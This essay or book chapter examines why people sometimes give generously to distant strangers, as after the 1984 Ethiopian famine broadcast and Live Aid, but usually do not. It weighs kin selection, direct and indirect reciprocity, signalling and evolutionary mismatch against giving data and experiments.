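# Evolved altruism and the suffering of distant strangers

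## Two facts about helping strangers that need explaining

People sometimes help strangers at a cost to themselves, and biologists and psychologists have long found this harder to explain than help within a family. Natural selection spreads traits that lead to more descendants, and feeding someone else's children on another continent doesn't seem to do that the way feeding one's own does. One common explanation is that human concern for others evolved in small groups, where the people in need were mostly relatives or partners in exchange, and a starving stranger on television is neither. Any such explanation has to account for why people sometimes give generously to distant strangers and why, far more often, they don't. People did both during the Ethiopian famine of 1984.

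### The broadcast from Korem

On 23 October 1984 the BBC led its lunchtime and early evening news with a report from Korem, a small town in northern Ethiopia where thousands of people had come in search of food. Michael Buerk spoke the commentary and Mohamed Amin, a Kenyan cameraman, filmed it. Buerk told viewers that a child or an adult was dying there every twenty minutes. Suzanne Franks, in *Reporting the Ethiopian Famine*, puts the audience for that night's nine o'clock bulletin at 7.4 million and estimates that almost a third of British adults saw the pictures over the following days. According to Franks (2014), in *Reporting famine; changing nothing*, well over 400 television stations around the world showed the report, and the American network NBC kept Buerk's voice on it, which it hardly ever did.

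Time's *TV film triggers a flood of aid*, published the week after the broadcast, reports that Americans sent contributions to relief agencies within hours. In Britain the singer Bob Geldof saw the report, wrote a charity single with Midge Ure under the name Band Aid, and in July 1985 put on Live Aid, two simultaneous concerts in London and Philadelphia. The Christian Science Monitor's *Legacy of rock's conscience*, written two years later, puts donations during and immediately after the concerts at nearly $80 million, and the total for the whole Band Aid project up to July 1987 at about $110 million.

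Histories often credit Live Aid alone with raising £150 million, which looks too high, at least for money that passed through Geldof's charity. The Band Aid Charitable Trust's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements Year Ended 30 November 2024* (2024) puts the trust's total income since its foundation at £148 million, including four decades of record royalties, a separate Ebola appeal and streaming revenue from old concert footage. The concerts were also only part of the response. The Disasters Emergency Committee, which runs joint appeals for the large British aid charities, counted just under £100 million in gifts from the British public for famine relief in Africa between April 1984 and September 1985, about a third of which went to Band Aid.

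Hardly any of these donors can have had family at Korem, and the people there could not repay them. Most would never learn who had sent the grain. Donors may still have gained something from people at home, such as a better reputation among friends who had watched the same concert. The response in 1984 was not unique. *Famine Relief in Perspective* (2020), a history of humanitarian aid, reports that relief organisations raised so much after the 2004 tsunami that they had trouble using it. It also mentions an undercurrent of popular resistance in rich countries to ordinary development aid, which is the second fact that needs explaining.

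### What people give when there is no concert

By October 1984, diplomats, aid workers and some reporters had been trying to draw attention to the famine for two years, as Franks shows from British government papers, with almost no success. Mike Wooldridge, a BBC correspondent, visited the feeding camps in 1983 and again in March 1984 but could interest few editors in the story. Time called the response to two years of warnings "widespread indifference". A column in The Spectator (1984), a week or so after the broadcast, complained that very little tends to happen until somebody comes home with harrowing pictures of children.

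Those two years are weak evidence that the public did not care. Much of the indifference was among editors and officials, and people cannot respond to a famine they have not heard of. Some people had heard, and did respond. In July 1984, three months before Buerk's report, a Disasters Emergency Committee appeal for famine in Africa raised £9 million, then a record.

Giving in ordinary years is more informative, and only a small part of it goes to strangers abroad. Worldwide, 61% of people gave money in 2025, to charity, to a religious cause or directly to someone in need, and the average gift was 1% of income, according to the Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026). The average was 0.6% in Europe and 1.6% in Africa. These figures cover all causes. UK Fundraising, citing the same foundation's research, reports that 55%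 of people in Britain gave in 2025, typically £26 a month. Only 11% of those donors supported overseas aid or disaster relief, down from 19% in 2016. If the 55% and 11% figures cover the same period, about 6% of the population gave to overseas aid or disaster relief.

American figures are similar. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that $33 billion of the $617 billion Americans gave in 2025, about 5%, went to international affairs. The total includes gifts from foundations and corporations as well as individuals. Devex's *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid*, using slightly earlier figures, puts international giving at 0.12% of national income.

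Donations are a rough measure of concern, because some people cannot afford to give and others doubt that the money will arrive. In Ethiopia they had some reason for doubt, since both the government and the rebels used relief for their own purposes. People also help through their taxes. Atkinson, Backus and colleagues, in *Charitable Giving For Overseas Development*, put private British giving for overseas causes at only about a quarter of government development aid. These considerations make the small figures less damning, but they do not explain why the same households, with the same incomes and tax bills, gave so much more in the winter of 1984 than in the summer before it.

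A theory that easily explains one of these facts tends to explain the other poorly. If people care only about relatives and those likely to repay them, the 0.12% is unsurprising, but the $80 million raised in the days around a concert needs explaining. If people instead respond to suffering no matter whose it is, Live Aid is about what one would expect, but it is puzzling that people mostly do nothing when they know that children are dying this week of things a little money would prevent. Either theory is easy to patch, by adding "unless the pictures are vivid" to the first or "but attention is short" to the second. Such a patch is worth adding only if it also predicts something its inventor did not already know.

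### The pond and the envelope

Philosophers illustrate the contrast with two imaginary cases, each involving a single child. In the pond case, you walk past a shallow pond and see a small child drowning. Nobody else is around. You can wade in and pull the child out, but you would ruin a good pair of shoes and be late for work. In the envelope case, an aid charity writes to tell you that a donation no larger than the price of those shoes would save the life of a child in a poor country. A return envelope is enclosed, but you put the letter in the bin.

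Peter Singer, the philosopher who devised the pond, did so for the sake of a moral argument, but the pair is also useful as plain description. Nearly everyone who hears the first case expects to wade in. Hardly anyone regards the second as a remarkable thing to have done. (What people expect of themselves at an imaginary pond is of course no record of what they do at real ones.)

The cost and benefit are stipulated to be the same in both cases, and the child is a stranger in both, but almost everything else differs. At the pond, you can see a particular child a few yards away, and you are the only person who can help. The emergency will be over in five minutes, and you can check for yourself that the child is out of the water. The letter went to thousands of people and concerns a child nobody has yet picked out. You have to take the charity's word for what became of your money, and another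 envelope will come next month. With so many differences at once, comparing the two cases cannot show which ones explain why people respond differently, so researchers need experiments that vary one factor at a time.

The pond case also leaves more room for repayment than the envelope does, which matters for evolutionary explanations, even though people often treat the pond as the pure example of disinterested help. The child presumably lives nearby, and its parents and their neighbours will hear who pulled it out. The rescuer may be a stranger to the family at first but soon become a friend.

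Korem falls between the pond and envelope cases. As in the envelope case, the people there were thousands of miles away and very numerous, and viewers could reach them only through a charity. But as at the pond, viewers saw faces and watched people dying. So distance alone did not stop people from giving, though viewers did not have to wade into a pond and many of their gifts must have been small.

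### Two meanings of altruism

Whether the people who phoned in donations were altruists depends on what the word means. *Biological altruism* is behaviour that lowers the actor's expected reproduction and raises another's, whatever the motive. *Psychological altruism* is wanting another's good for its own sake, whatever the effect on reproduction. Biologists use the first sense and nearly everyone else uses the second, which has caused much confusion.

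Biological altruism and the desire to help others for their own sake can each occur without the other. When food runs out, the single cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* crawl together into a clump, and about a fifth of them die to form a stalk from which the rest scatter as spores. The stalk cells give up their own reproduction for that of the others, which is biological altruism, even though they have no nervous system and cannot want anything. A father who sits up all night with his feverish daughter does want her to get well for her own sake. But biologists count a surviving daughter as part of his reproductive success, so his care raises his expected reproduction and is not altruistic in their sense. Nor is it biological altruism when a woman of seventy with no family sends half her savings to Ethiopia, because she has no further reproduction to lose.

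Most Live Aid donors do not fit the biological definition of altruism well, because giving ten pounds in July 1985 almost certainly made no difference to how many children the donor went on to have. Even if any reduction in offspring counts, however small, selection acts on dispositions rather than single gifts. It acts through a disposition's average effect over all the occasions that trigger it, and it would hardly affect one that cost its bearer ten pounds once in a lifetime. An evolutionary explanation therefore has to cover the readiness to be moved by a stranger's distress, and whatever else that readiness led people to do over many generations.

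This is also why we have to distinguish the evolutionary cause of a trait from the motive of the person who has it. Someone eats a ripe peach because it tastes good, not to have more children. But the taste for sugar spread because ancestors who had it took in more energy and left more children. In the same way, genes for parental devotion spread because devoted parents left more surviving offspring, but the devotion those genes helped to build is a real desire for the child's good, so the father at the bedside is not secretly looking after his genes. People who conclude from evolutionary theory that all kindness is selfish underneath mistake the cause for a hidden motive.

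The reverse inference is also unsafe, because selection could have produced the same helpful behaviour through quite different motives, such as pity, fear of what the neighbours will think, or discomfort at the sight of suffering and a wish to make it stop. Some of the people who watched the report from Korem presumably gave out of concern for the starving, some to stop thinking about them, and others to be part of the concert. A donation adds the same amount to the total whatever its motive, so the total does not show how many donors were psychological altruists.

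### Partiality, and two mechanisms under one name

*Partiality* is giving more weight to the interests of those who stand in a special relation to the agent, such as a child, a friend, a colleague, or perhaps a compatriot. A partial person can still give a good deal of weight to the interests of others. A mother who pays for her son's piano lessons and sends a smaller sum to famine relief is partial, and she may be a psychological altruist towards both her son and the people the relief helps. The definition leaves open why the relation matters to her and whether it should.

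Partiality does not by itself explain the gap between the pond and the envelope, because both children are strangers. The rescuer's only special relation to the child in the water, if he has one, is that he happens to be walking past, and it takes some argument to show that this is the same kind of relation as friendship. A parent who saves her own child before another in the same pond clearly shows partiality, but a passer-by who saves one unknown child and ignores another may be showing something other than partiality.

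The phrase "kin-based reciprocity", as an explanation of partiality, conflates two mechanisms. In one, a gene for helping spreads because relatives tend to carry the same gene (Hamilton's rule states how close the relative must be, given how much the helper loses and the relative gains). In the other, helping benefits the helper because the person helped is likely to return it. In a small group where most of one's partners are also cousins, both mechanisms usually favour helping the same people, which is probably why the phrase sounds natural. But they predict different treatment of a brother who never helps anyone and an unrelated neighbour who always returns a favour. If help depends on relatedness, the brother should keep receiving it, whereas if it depends on repayment, it should go to the neighbour and stop if he stops returning it.

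Both mechanisms predict very little help for a stranger at Korem. He is no more likely than a randomly chosen person to share a given gene with a British viewer, and he will not repay the gift. The mechanisms differ in what they predict would increase giving. If kinship drives giving, learning of a family connection should increase it, even when the gift is anonymous and the recipient can never repay anyone. If repayment drives giving, a family connection should matter only to the extent that it makes repayment more likely, and an unrelated recipient who could one day repay the donor should receive as much help as a cousin.

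## Kin selection and reciprocity, and what each predicts about strangers

Biologists can write each mechanism as a short inequality, and the inequalities show how far each one reaches. The one for kin came first. W. D. Hamilton, then a graduate student in London, published his model in two parts. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced "inclusive fitness", which counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives as well as its own, giving each effect a weight equal to the relatedness. The condition that biologists took from the model, Hamilton's rule, is

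rb > c

A gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the recipient's gain, and c is the helper's loss. Both b and c are measured in expected offspring.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule follows from comparing two averages. Suppose a gene makes each of its carriers help one partner, and a fraction p of the population carries it. (People have two copies of most genes, which complicates the bookkeeping but not the result.) With probability r, two partners have the same version of the gene because they inherited it from a recent common ancestor. Otherwise the partner is like anybody else in the population, and carries the gene with probability p. So a carrier's partner is also a carrier with probability r + (1 − r)p, while for a non-carrier's partner the probability is only (1 − r)p. Anyone whose partner is a carrier receives b,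 and only carriers pay c. On average, then,

carriers gain b[r + (1 − r)p] − c

non-carriers gain b(1 − r)p

The terms in p cancel when we subtract, and the difference is rb − c. The gene spreads if this is positive.

Suppose that helping reduces the helper's expected number of children by 0.1, perhaps through a small risk of death. Kin selection favours helping a full sibling (r = 1/2) only if the sibling gains more than 0.2 children on average, and a first cousin (r = 1/8) only if the cousin gains more than 0.8. For a stranger, r is zero, so no gain is large enough. An article in The Conversation repeats a rumour that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane anticipated this reasoning in a pub, when he offered to lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Those numbers would only break even, and kin selection would favour the sacrifice only for at least three brothers or nine cousins.

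A stranger counts as zero even though strangers have genes in common. Suppose nine people in ten carry the helping gene. A carrier who helps a stranger is usually helping another carrier, but non-carriers are just as likely to be helped by strangers. Since non-carriers receive as much help as anyone else without giving any, they leave more offspring, and the gene gets rarer. When siblings help each other, more of the help goes to carriers, because a carrier's sibling carries the gene 95% of the time and a non-carrier's sibling 45% of the time. r measures that gap of one half, which stays the same however common the gene is.

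Kin selection acts only on genes that differ between people, because a gene everybody already has cannot spread any further, whoever its carriers help. Where people differ, a stranger is no more likely to share a person's variant than a random member of the population is. This answers the objection the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn made in the 1970s, that all humans share nearly all their genes and so selection ought to favour kindness to everyone. Relatedness does depend somewhat on the population used for comparison. Members of one hunting band may be slightly related when compared with a whole region, but unrelated when compared with one another. The relatedness of a British viewer and a farmer at Korem is about zero by either comparison.

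The rule sets a threshold for when to help, but people also misread it as advice to give help in proportion to relatedness, such as half as much to a half-sibling as to a full sibling. Someone with one loaf, a hungry brother and an equally hungry cousin passes on the most copies of the gene by feeding only the brother until he is so full that another slice would do the cousin more than four times as much good.

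### A test with robots, and a dispute about the mathematics

Few studies have tested the rule quantitatively in the wild, because costs and benefits in offspring are very hard to measure. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) tested it using a long-running field study of these small birds, which often help to feed other birds' chicks. Helpers were less likely to survive, but the gains to their relatives outweighed that loss, and the researchers concluded that the rule held.

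Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the difficulty by setting the costs and benefits themselves. They simulated groups of eight robots that searched an arena for food items and pushed them to a wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or split it among the other seven. Thirty-three genes, random at the start, set the connections of the neural network that controlled each robot's steering and sharing. Robots that collected more reward passed on more copies of their genes. The researchers varied relatedness by changing how many clones each group contained, and combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each combination, they ran twenty separate populations for 500 generations.

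Sharing rose to high levels wherever r was greater than c/b and fell almost to nothing wherever r was smaller. Where the two were equal, average sharing stayed near its starting level of one half, drifting up in some populations and down in others, as expected when selection favors neither sharing nor keeping. The unrelated robots, which matter most for the question of strangers, evolved to keep nearly everything even when sharing cost only a hundredth of what it gave to others. The robots could not remember past encounters or pick out particular partners, so repayment cannot have affected these results.

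The experiment also addressed the worry that the rule depends on genes having small and separate effects, as textbook derivations assume. In one set of tests, about 40% of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and the rule still predicted where sharing evolved. But Waibel and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that a shared item was worth the same whether or not the other robots shared too, so the payoffs added up.

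Whether payoffs add up is central to a dispute that Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson began in 2010 with *The Evolution of Eusociality*, a Nature paper about insect colonies whose workers do not breed. They argued that Hamilton's rule holds only under narrow assumptions, and that ordinary population genetics can explain the same results without it. They also thought biologists had cause and effect backwards in insects. In their view, daughters first stay at a nest because it is worth defending, and the colony consists of close relatives as a result. More than 130 biologists signed a reply in the same journal in 2011. They said Nowak and his co-authors had misunderstood the theory and overlooked its successes, such as its predictions about the ratio of males to females that insect colonies raise. Nowak and his co-authors answered that the critics had not addressed the mathematics.

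I think much of the quarrel is about what b and c stand for, and a small example makes this easier to see. 

Suppose two people can haul a boat ashore only if both pull. Pulling lowers a person's fitness by 1, whether or not the other pulls, and landing the boat raises each person's fitness by 3. The benefit of one person's pulling to the other depends on whether the other is also pulling, so there is no single b for Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for helping spreads if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost (rb > c). Among unrelated people, a gene for pulling spreads once more than a third of the population has it, although under the simple rule it could never spread, because r = 0. Defenders of the rule reply that b and c should be averages, estimated afresh for each state of the population. Once more than a third of people pull, pulling raises the puller's own fitness on average,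 so c is negative and the rule gives the right answer. This version is always correct, but we need to know a good deal about the state of the population before we can fill in the numbers, and critics complain that it predicts nothing.

The claim about insects has held up less well. Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller reworked the 2010 model in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015) and found that relatedness did play a causal role in it. The dispute makes little difference to the predictions about strangers. Hauling the boat is not biological altruism if the puller gains from it overall. Neither side denies that a gene for unreciprocated help that lowers the helper's fitness can spread only if the benefits go disproportionately to other carriers.

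### How people recognise their relatives

People can't see genes, so a disposition to favour relatives must rely on observable cues. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, discussed the evolution of social discrimination, meaning treating others differently according to how closely related they are. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the mind computes a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an unconscious estimate of relatedness based on cues that correlated with actual relatedness among ancestral hunter-gatherers.

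They tested the idea on siblings, using two cues. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is very good evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child never saw its older sibling as a newborn, so it has to rely on how long the two lived together as children. More than 600 people took part, according to a news release from the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Tooby and Cosmides worked. People who had not seen their mother care for the sibling helped that sibling more the longer they had lived together, but the years together made little difference among people who had seen it.

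The same cues also predicted how disgusted people were by the thought of sex with the sibling, which is the most persuasive part of the study. Parents teaching children to be nice to their siblings would not easily explain why the same pattern appears in sexual disgust, or why living together matters only when the better cue is missing. Still, the data are self-reported and observational, and other differences between older and younger siblings could account for some of the pattern.

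If people rely on such cues, they should sometimes misjudge relatedness, and they do. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020), a study of families with full, half and step-siblings, found that having lived together mattered more for sibling relations than genetic relatedness did. A stepbrother raised in the same home may therefore be treated more like a brother than a half-brother raised elsewhere. Viewers get neither cue from people on television. Facial resemblance might have some effect, since experiments that manipulate it find more goodwill towards faces like one's own, but few British viewers probably saw a family resemblance in the people at Korem.

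### Donors and recipients with the same surname

People also learn who their relatives are by being told, and names carry some of that information. Sisco and Weber (2019), in *Examining charitable giving in real-world online donations*, used shared surnames as a sign of kinship. They collected 558,067 donations, worth $44 million, to 9,264 campaigns on GoFundMe, a website where people ask the public for money, most often for medical bills. Donors who shared the recipient's surname gave $29.27 more than those who did not, after adjustment for the campaign and several other factors. That is a large difference, since the average gift was about $60 from women and $85 from men.

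Surnames are a rough guide to kinship. Married sisters may have different surnames, and husbands and wives often share one without being genetic relatives. Chance matches are a smaller problem, which Sisco and Weber estimate at only about 2% of the matches. Only about 1% of donations went to someone with the donor's surname, but an unknown number of the rest went to relatives with other names, so the data cannot be used to measure how often people give to family.

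The finding fits kin selection, but it fits reciprocity nearly as well. Someone who gives to a cousin's surgery fund will see her again at weddings and funerals, and the whole family can read the list of donors. Anonymous gifts would help separate the two explanations, but this analysis excluded them. An exploratory result also suggests that being seen to give mattered, since apparent relatives adjusted their gifts to the amounts already on the page more than other donors did. Donors who cared only about the recipient's need would probably take less notice of what others had given.

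### Trivers and the drowning man

Kinship leaves much of human helping unexplained. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) reviews earlier research on who helps whom, which found that kinship usually matters but that people also help many non-relatives. Robert Trivers gave the standard explanation for helping non-relatives in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), and his first example, like Singer's, was a person drowning.

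Trivers supposed that a man in the water has a one-half chance of dying if nobody goes in after him. If someone does, there is a one-in-twenty chance that both men drown, and otherwise both survive. If they are unrelated and this happens only once, the rescuer gains nothing from taking the risk. But suppose their roles are later reversed, with the same odds. Two men who rescue each other each face a one-in-twenty risk twice, or about one in ten altogether, compared with one in two if neither helps the other. If everyone gets into trouble in the water sooner or later, rescuers who can count on each other will leave more descendants than people who never rescue anyone.

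A man can do better by accepting rescue from drowning and then refusing to help his rescuer when his turn comes. Trivers answered that such a cheat would lose later help, provided that the two live near each other for long enough and people can tell who has cheated. He thought much human emotion, including gratitude, guilt, sympathy and anger at cheats, had evolved to manage such exchanges. He suggested that sympathy grows with how much the other person stands to gain, so that even a stranger in desperate need can arouse it.

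Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, puts the condition in a simple form. Two players meet repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability w that they will meet again. A player who helps pays c, and the other gains b. Suppose one player helps in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the partner did last, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Two such players help each other every time, and since the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), each collects (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who never helps gets b once from a tit-for-tat partner and nothing afterwards. So helping holds its own against cheating if

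(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

which simplifies to b/c > 1/w. If help is worth three times what it costs, the chance of another meeting must be more than one in three.

In this model, each act of help leaves the helper worse off at the time, but those who help partners who help back do better over the whole series than they would by refusing. So although Trivers called this altruism, it is not biological altruism in the sense defined earlier.

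Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one player fails to help by mistake, the partner retaliates, then the first player retaliates in turn, and this can continue indefinitely. A more forgiving version does better when people make mistakes. After a partner refuses, it still helps with probability 1 − c/b, where b is the recipient's gain and c is the helper's loss. If the gain is three times the loss, it forgives two refusals in three.

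Reciprocity may also be harder to evolve than the inequality suggests. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) used simulated robots that could help a partner while foraging. Robots without memory behaved as Hamilton's rule predicts, helping clones a great deal and unrelated robots hardly at all. Robots with memory did not evolve reciprocity. The study's explanation is that returning favours takes many genetic changes, most of which are useless until the others are in place. Humans do return favours, so the result leaves open how the habit began, and it may help explain why few other animals have it.

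For a famine victim whom the donor will never meet, w is zero, so reciprocity cannot favor helping, however high the ratio of benefit to cost. People also help in one-off encounters nearer home, where w looks just as low. At the pond, w is higher because the child's family is nearby.

### Reputation

Direct reciprocity needs the same two people to meet again, but someone who helps a neighbour may later get help from a third person who heard about it. In Nowak's model of indirect reciprocity, any two players meet only once, and each player knows another's reputation with probability q. Helpers help anyone they do not know to be a defector, meaning someone who never helps. Among helpers, a helper loses c as a donor and gains b as a recipient, for a net gain of b − c over the two encounters. A defector gives nothing but still receives help from everyone who does not know his reputation, so he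 gains b(1 − q). Helping can persist if b − c > b(1 − q), or b/c > 1/q.

The formula for indirect reciprocity has the same form as the one for direct reciprocity, but it replaces the chance of meeting again with the chance that one's reputation is known. If the recipient gains three times what the helper gives up, more than a third of the people the helper deals with must know the helper's record for selection to favor helping. Small communities probably meet that condition easily. People in a large city may meet it among colleagues and friends but not among strangers on a bus.

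This is the first mechanism here that could lead someone to send money to Ethiopia, because the people who help the donor in return need not be the people who receive the grain. But the explanation is only partial. In the model, recipients belong to the same community as the donors and may be donors next time, so the community has a reason to keep track of who helps its members. It is less clear why people in Leeds should think better of a colleague for feeding people in Korem, who will never do anything for anyone in Leeds. If they do think better of her, she can benefit from giving, but we can't tell from the rule alone which kinds of help will impress the neighbours.

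### Giving in front of an audience

Signalling could explain gifts to strangers. People at home may admire such a gift for what it shows about the donor, such as that she has money to spare or that she would help them too. The gift has to cost something, or anyone could send the same signal. Biologists have applied this idea to mates, friends and business partners. If it is right, donors should sometimes compete to look the most generous.

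Raihani and Smith (2015), in *Competitive helping in online giving*, looked for such competition on 2,561 fundraising pages for runners in the 2014 London Marathon. Each page showed the runner's photograph and listed earlier donors and the amounts they gave. The researchers asked people in the United States to rate the runners' attractiveness, then looked at what donors did after a large gift, defined as more than £50 and at least twice the page's average. They could tell the donor's sex for 668 of these large gifts.

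Men gave about £10 more after a large gift than men had given before it. When the large gift came from another man and the runner was a woman in the top quarter for attractiveness, they gave a further £28. Women showed no such pattern with attractive male runners. Nearly all the donors knew the runner personally, so they had an audience whose opinion mattered to them. The people the charity helped were not involved in the competition between donors. Raihani and Smith do not claim that the men did this consciously or that it won them partners.

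The £28 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly £8, and it comes from one particular combination of donor, rival and runner. Sisco and Weber tested the same idea more loosely in the much larger GoFundMe data, comparing gifts made when more or fewer of the donors visible on the page were women. Men's gifts responded differently from women's, as signalling would suggest, but in the main analysis, going from no visible women to only women raised a man's expected gift by less than a dollar. This test did not consider attractiveness or a rival's large gift, so it does not contradict the marathon result. It does make it unlikely that showing off to the opposite sex explains much of what people ordinarily give.

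The evidence that people give more when seen is somewhat better. Sisco and Weber cite a review of 117 papers in which people were more generous when others could observe them, though the correlation was small. On GoFundMe, 21% of donations were anonymous to the public, and their median was $35, against $50 for all donations. Donors chose whether to be anonymous, so the gap may only mean that people who give small sums prefer not to have their names beside them. Recipients could still see who had given, so even anonymous donors could be repaid directly.

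The researchers surveyed 173 people who had given anonymously on the site about their motives. They asked about every selfish reason they could think of, including guilt and the pleasure of giving, and whether the donor had ever told anyone about the gift. Eleven per cent answered no to every question. That is a small minority, and people may misreport their motives, but this standard would also exclude somebody who gave out of real concern and later mentioned it to her husband.

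### An anonymous gift and a public one

Suppose a donor gives £20 to a famine appeal. In one case she puts a banknote in a collecting tin and tells nobody. In the other she gives under her own name on a colleague's fundraising page, and 30% (an invented figure) of the people whose help she may later need learn of it. The recipients are unrelated to her and will never meet her, so r and w are zero in both cases, and only q differs.

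In the reputation model, b is both the benefit one player gives and the benefit another player later gets. But the donor at home gets back only what it is worth to her to be treated better by people who know about the gift, not the value of a child's life in Ethiopia. With q = 0.3, that better treatment must be worth more than £20/0.3, or about £67, for the £20 gift to leave her better off.

| Mechanism | Anonymous gift of £20 | Public gift of £20 |
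|---|---|---|
| Kin selection (rb > c) | r = 0: no gift, however great the need | r = 0: no gift |
| Direct reciprocity (wb > c) | w = 0: no gift | w = 0: no gift from the hope of repayment by the recipients |
| Indirect reciprocity (qb > c) | q = 0: no gift | q = 0.3: a gift, if better treatment by those who know is worth more than £67 |
| Signalling | No audience: no gift | A gift, and a larger one if the donor wants to impress someone or outdo a rival |

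Nowak's five rules include two further mechanisms, and neither changes the table much. In one, helpers do well because they live in clusters and mostly help their immediate neighbours. In the other, groups with many helpers grow and split faster than groups with few. Both can favour help within one's own circle or group, but the people of Korem were outside a British donor's circle and group.

The public column also implies that if donors give only for reputation, recipients' need affects their giving only as far as their audience cares about it. This is awkward for charities, because such a donor would choose a well-known appeal over a more useful one that their colleagues had never heard of.

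All four mechanisms predict no gifts in the anonymous column, yet people do put money into collecting tins. These gifts don't refute the mechanisms because, as with the £10 donor of 1985, the disposition behind a gift has to bring an evolutionary benefit only on average, not every time someone gives. A readiness to help people in visible distress could have spread if most of those people were relatives, or neighbours who would return the favour, or if others were usually watching. It could then still lead someone to give when r, w and q are all zero.

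## Evolutionary mismatch, and whether helping strangers is a mistake

*Evolutionary mismatch* occurs when selection favours a trait for its effects in one environment, but the trait no longer has those effects in another. Anonymous gifts to strangers are an example if they come from a disposition that evolved under other conditions.

Newly hatched sea turtles are a clear case of evolutionary mismatch. They emerge at night and crawl towards the brightest stretch of low horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea, because open water reflects more of the night sky than dunes do. Where people have put lamps along the shore, many hatchlings crawl inland and die. The trait is crawling towards light, the cue that triggers it is brightness near the horizon, the ancestral link between cue and benefit is that brightness led to safety, and the change that broke the link is the lamps. Anyone who claims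 a mismatch has to identify all four parts. When people make the claim about human kindness, they tend to be specific about the trait and the change but guess at the cue and the ancestral link.

A mismatched trait is easy to confuse with a by-product, which never had a benefit of its own, or with a trait that often fails but is still useful on average. The redness of blood is a by-product of the chemistry of the molecule that carries oxygen, and it did nothing for our ancestors. A deer that bolts at every rustle usually runs from nothing, but a wasted sprint does little harm compared with being caught by a wolf. The deer's ancestors wasted just as many sprints. Imagining the old environment restored helps tell these cases apart. Without lamps, the turtle hatchlings would reach the sea, but the deer would still bolt at rustles and the redness of blood would still do nothing.

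Calling help for strangers a "mistake" in this sense means only that helping no longer makes the helper more likely to leave descendants, as it once did. It doesn't criticize the helper, and whether the change should trouble anyone is an ethical question.

### Two claims under one name

Writers use mismatch to explain both why people help strangers and why they don't. The *misfiring claim* is that we help strangers because cues such as a crying face once signalled relatives or future partners. Richard Dawkins made it popular in *The God Delusion* (2006). A reed warbler feeds whatever gapes and squawks in its nest, and so it sometimes raises a cuckoo. In the same way, Dawkins argued, our ancestors lived in small bands and could follow a simple rule of kindness to those around them, and people in cities still follow it. He called the results "blessed, precious mistakes". (The warbler is an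 imperfect example, since the cuckoo evolved to exploit the cue, whereas nobody designed cities to exploit human kindness.)

Burnham and Johnson (2005), in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, defend a version of this claim about laboratory experiments in which people pay to help anonymous partners they will never meet again. They consider this behaviour maladaptive and think individual selection can explain it without competition between groups. Hagen and Hammerstein (2006), in *Game theory and human evolution*, also criticise the rival explanation based on group-level norms, and conclude that the experiments show limits in how economists and biologists think about the mind.

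The *missing-cue claim* is that we fail to help distant people because we learn of their need without the cues that trigger help, such as a face, a cry, or a person within reach. For most of human history, nobody could hear of a famine thousands of miles away or do anything about it, so there was no selection for responding to statistics about distant suffering.

By the strict definition, this second kind of failure is hardly a mismatch. If concern for others spread because it helped relatives and partners, someone who ignores a statistic about strangers loses no descendants by it. She only fails to act on her own wish to prevent suffering, if she has one. The missing-cue claim describes a true mismatch when the person in need is a relative. Suppose a man working abroad learns from a text message, without seeing a face or hearing a voice, that floods have destroyed his brother's house. If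 help depends on such cues, he should send less than he would after a video call, even though r is one half in both cases. This would test the claim better than statistics about strangers, because kin selection predicts no help for strangers however their need is presented.

The misfiring claim and the missing-cue claim both predict that people will respond to a stranger's face on television. On the misfiring claim, they respond because the face and the tears are there, even though the kinship and the chance of repayment are not. On the missing-cue claim, they respond because the broadcast restores some of the cues that distance removed. Neither claim predicts much response to a printed statistic. The claims are compatible, and a disposition to help when certain cues are present could make both true. People with that disposition would sometimes help where it brings them no benefit and sometimes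 ignore need they would have wanted to relieve.

The events of 1984 fit the misfiring claim well, since few people responded to two years of written warnings but millions responded to a few minutes of film. They fit equally well with the simpler idea that people respond to whatever is vivid. The misfiring claim adds to that idea only if we can use it to predict which vivid things should matter. If the cues once signalled kin and partners, then a face that resembles the viewer's, or a voice in her own dialect, should raise more money than an equally vivid foreign one. The misfiring claim also assumes that our ancestors seldom dealt with people they would never see again.

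### Whether our ancestors met strangers

Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, reject that picture of the past. They wanted to explain "strong reciprocity", a willingness to return kindness and punish unfairness even at a loss to oneself and with nothing to gain later. In a typical experiment, one player decides whether to cooperate, and an anonymous partner sees the choice and responds. The two never meet again. Between 40 and 60% of the partners return the first player's cooperation, and about as many keep everything.

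Fehr and Henrich's evidence about the past comes mostly from recent foragers. An average !Kung adult in the Kalahari had about 24 long-distance exchange partners, and keeping up with them meant travelling across an area of at least 10,000 square kilometres that held more than a thousand people. In the drought of 1952, seven groups converged on a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Pintupi Australians who grew up without contact with Europeans described often meeting complete strangers in the desert, some friendly and some violent. Aboriginal groups had elaborate rituals for bringing strangers into camp and usually killed strangers who did not perform them. Fehr and Henrich ask why such rituals would exist if foragers never met strangers.

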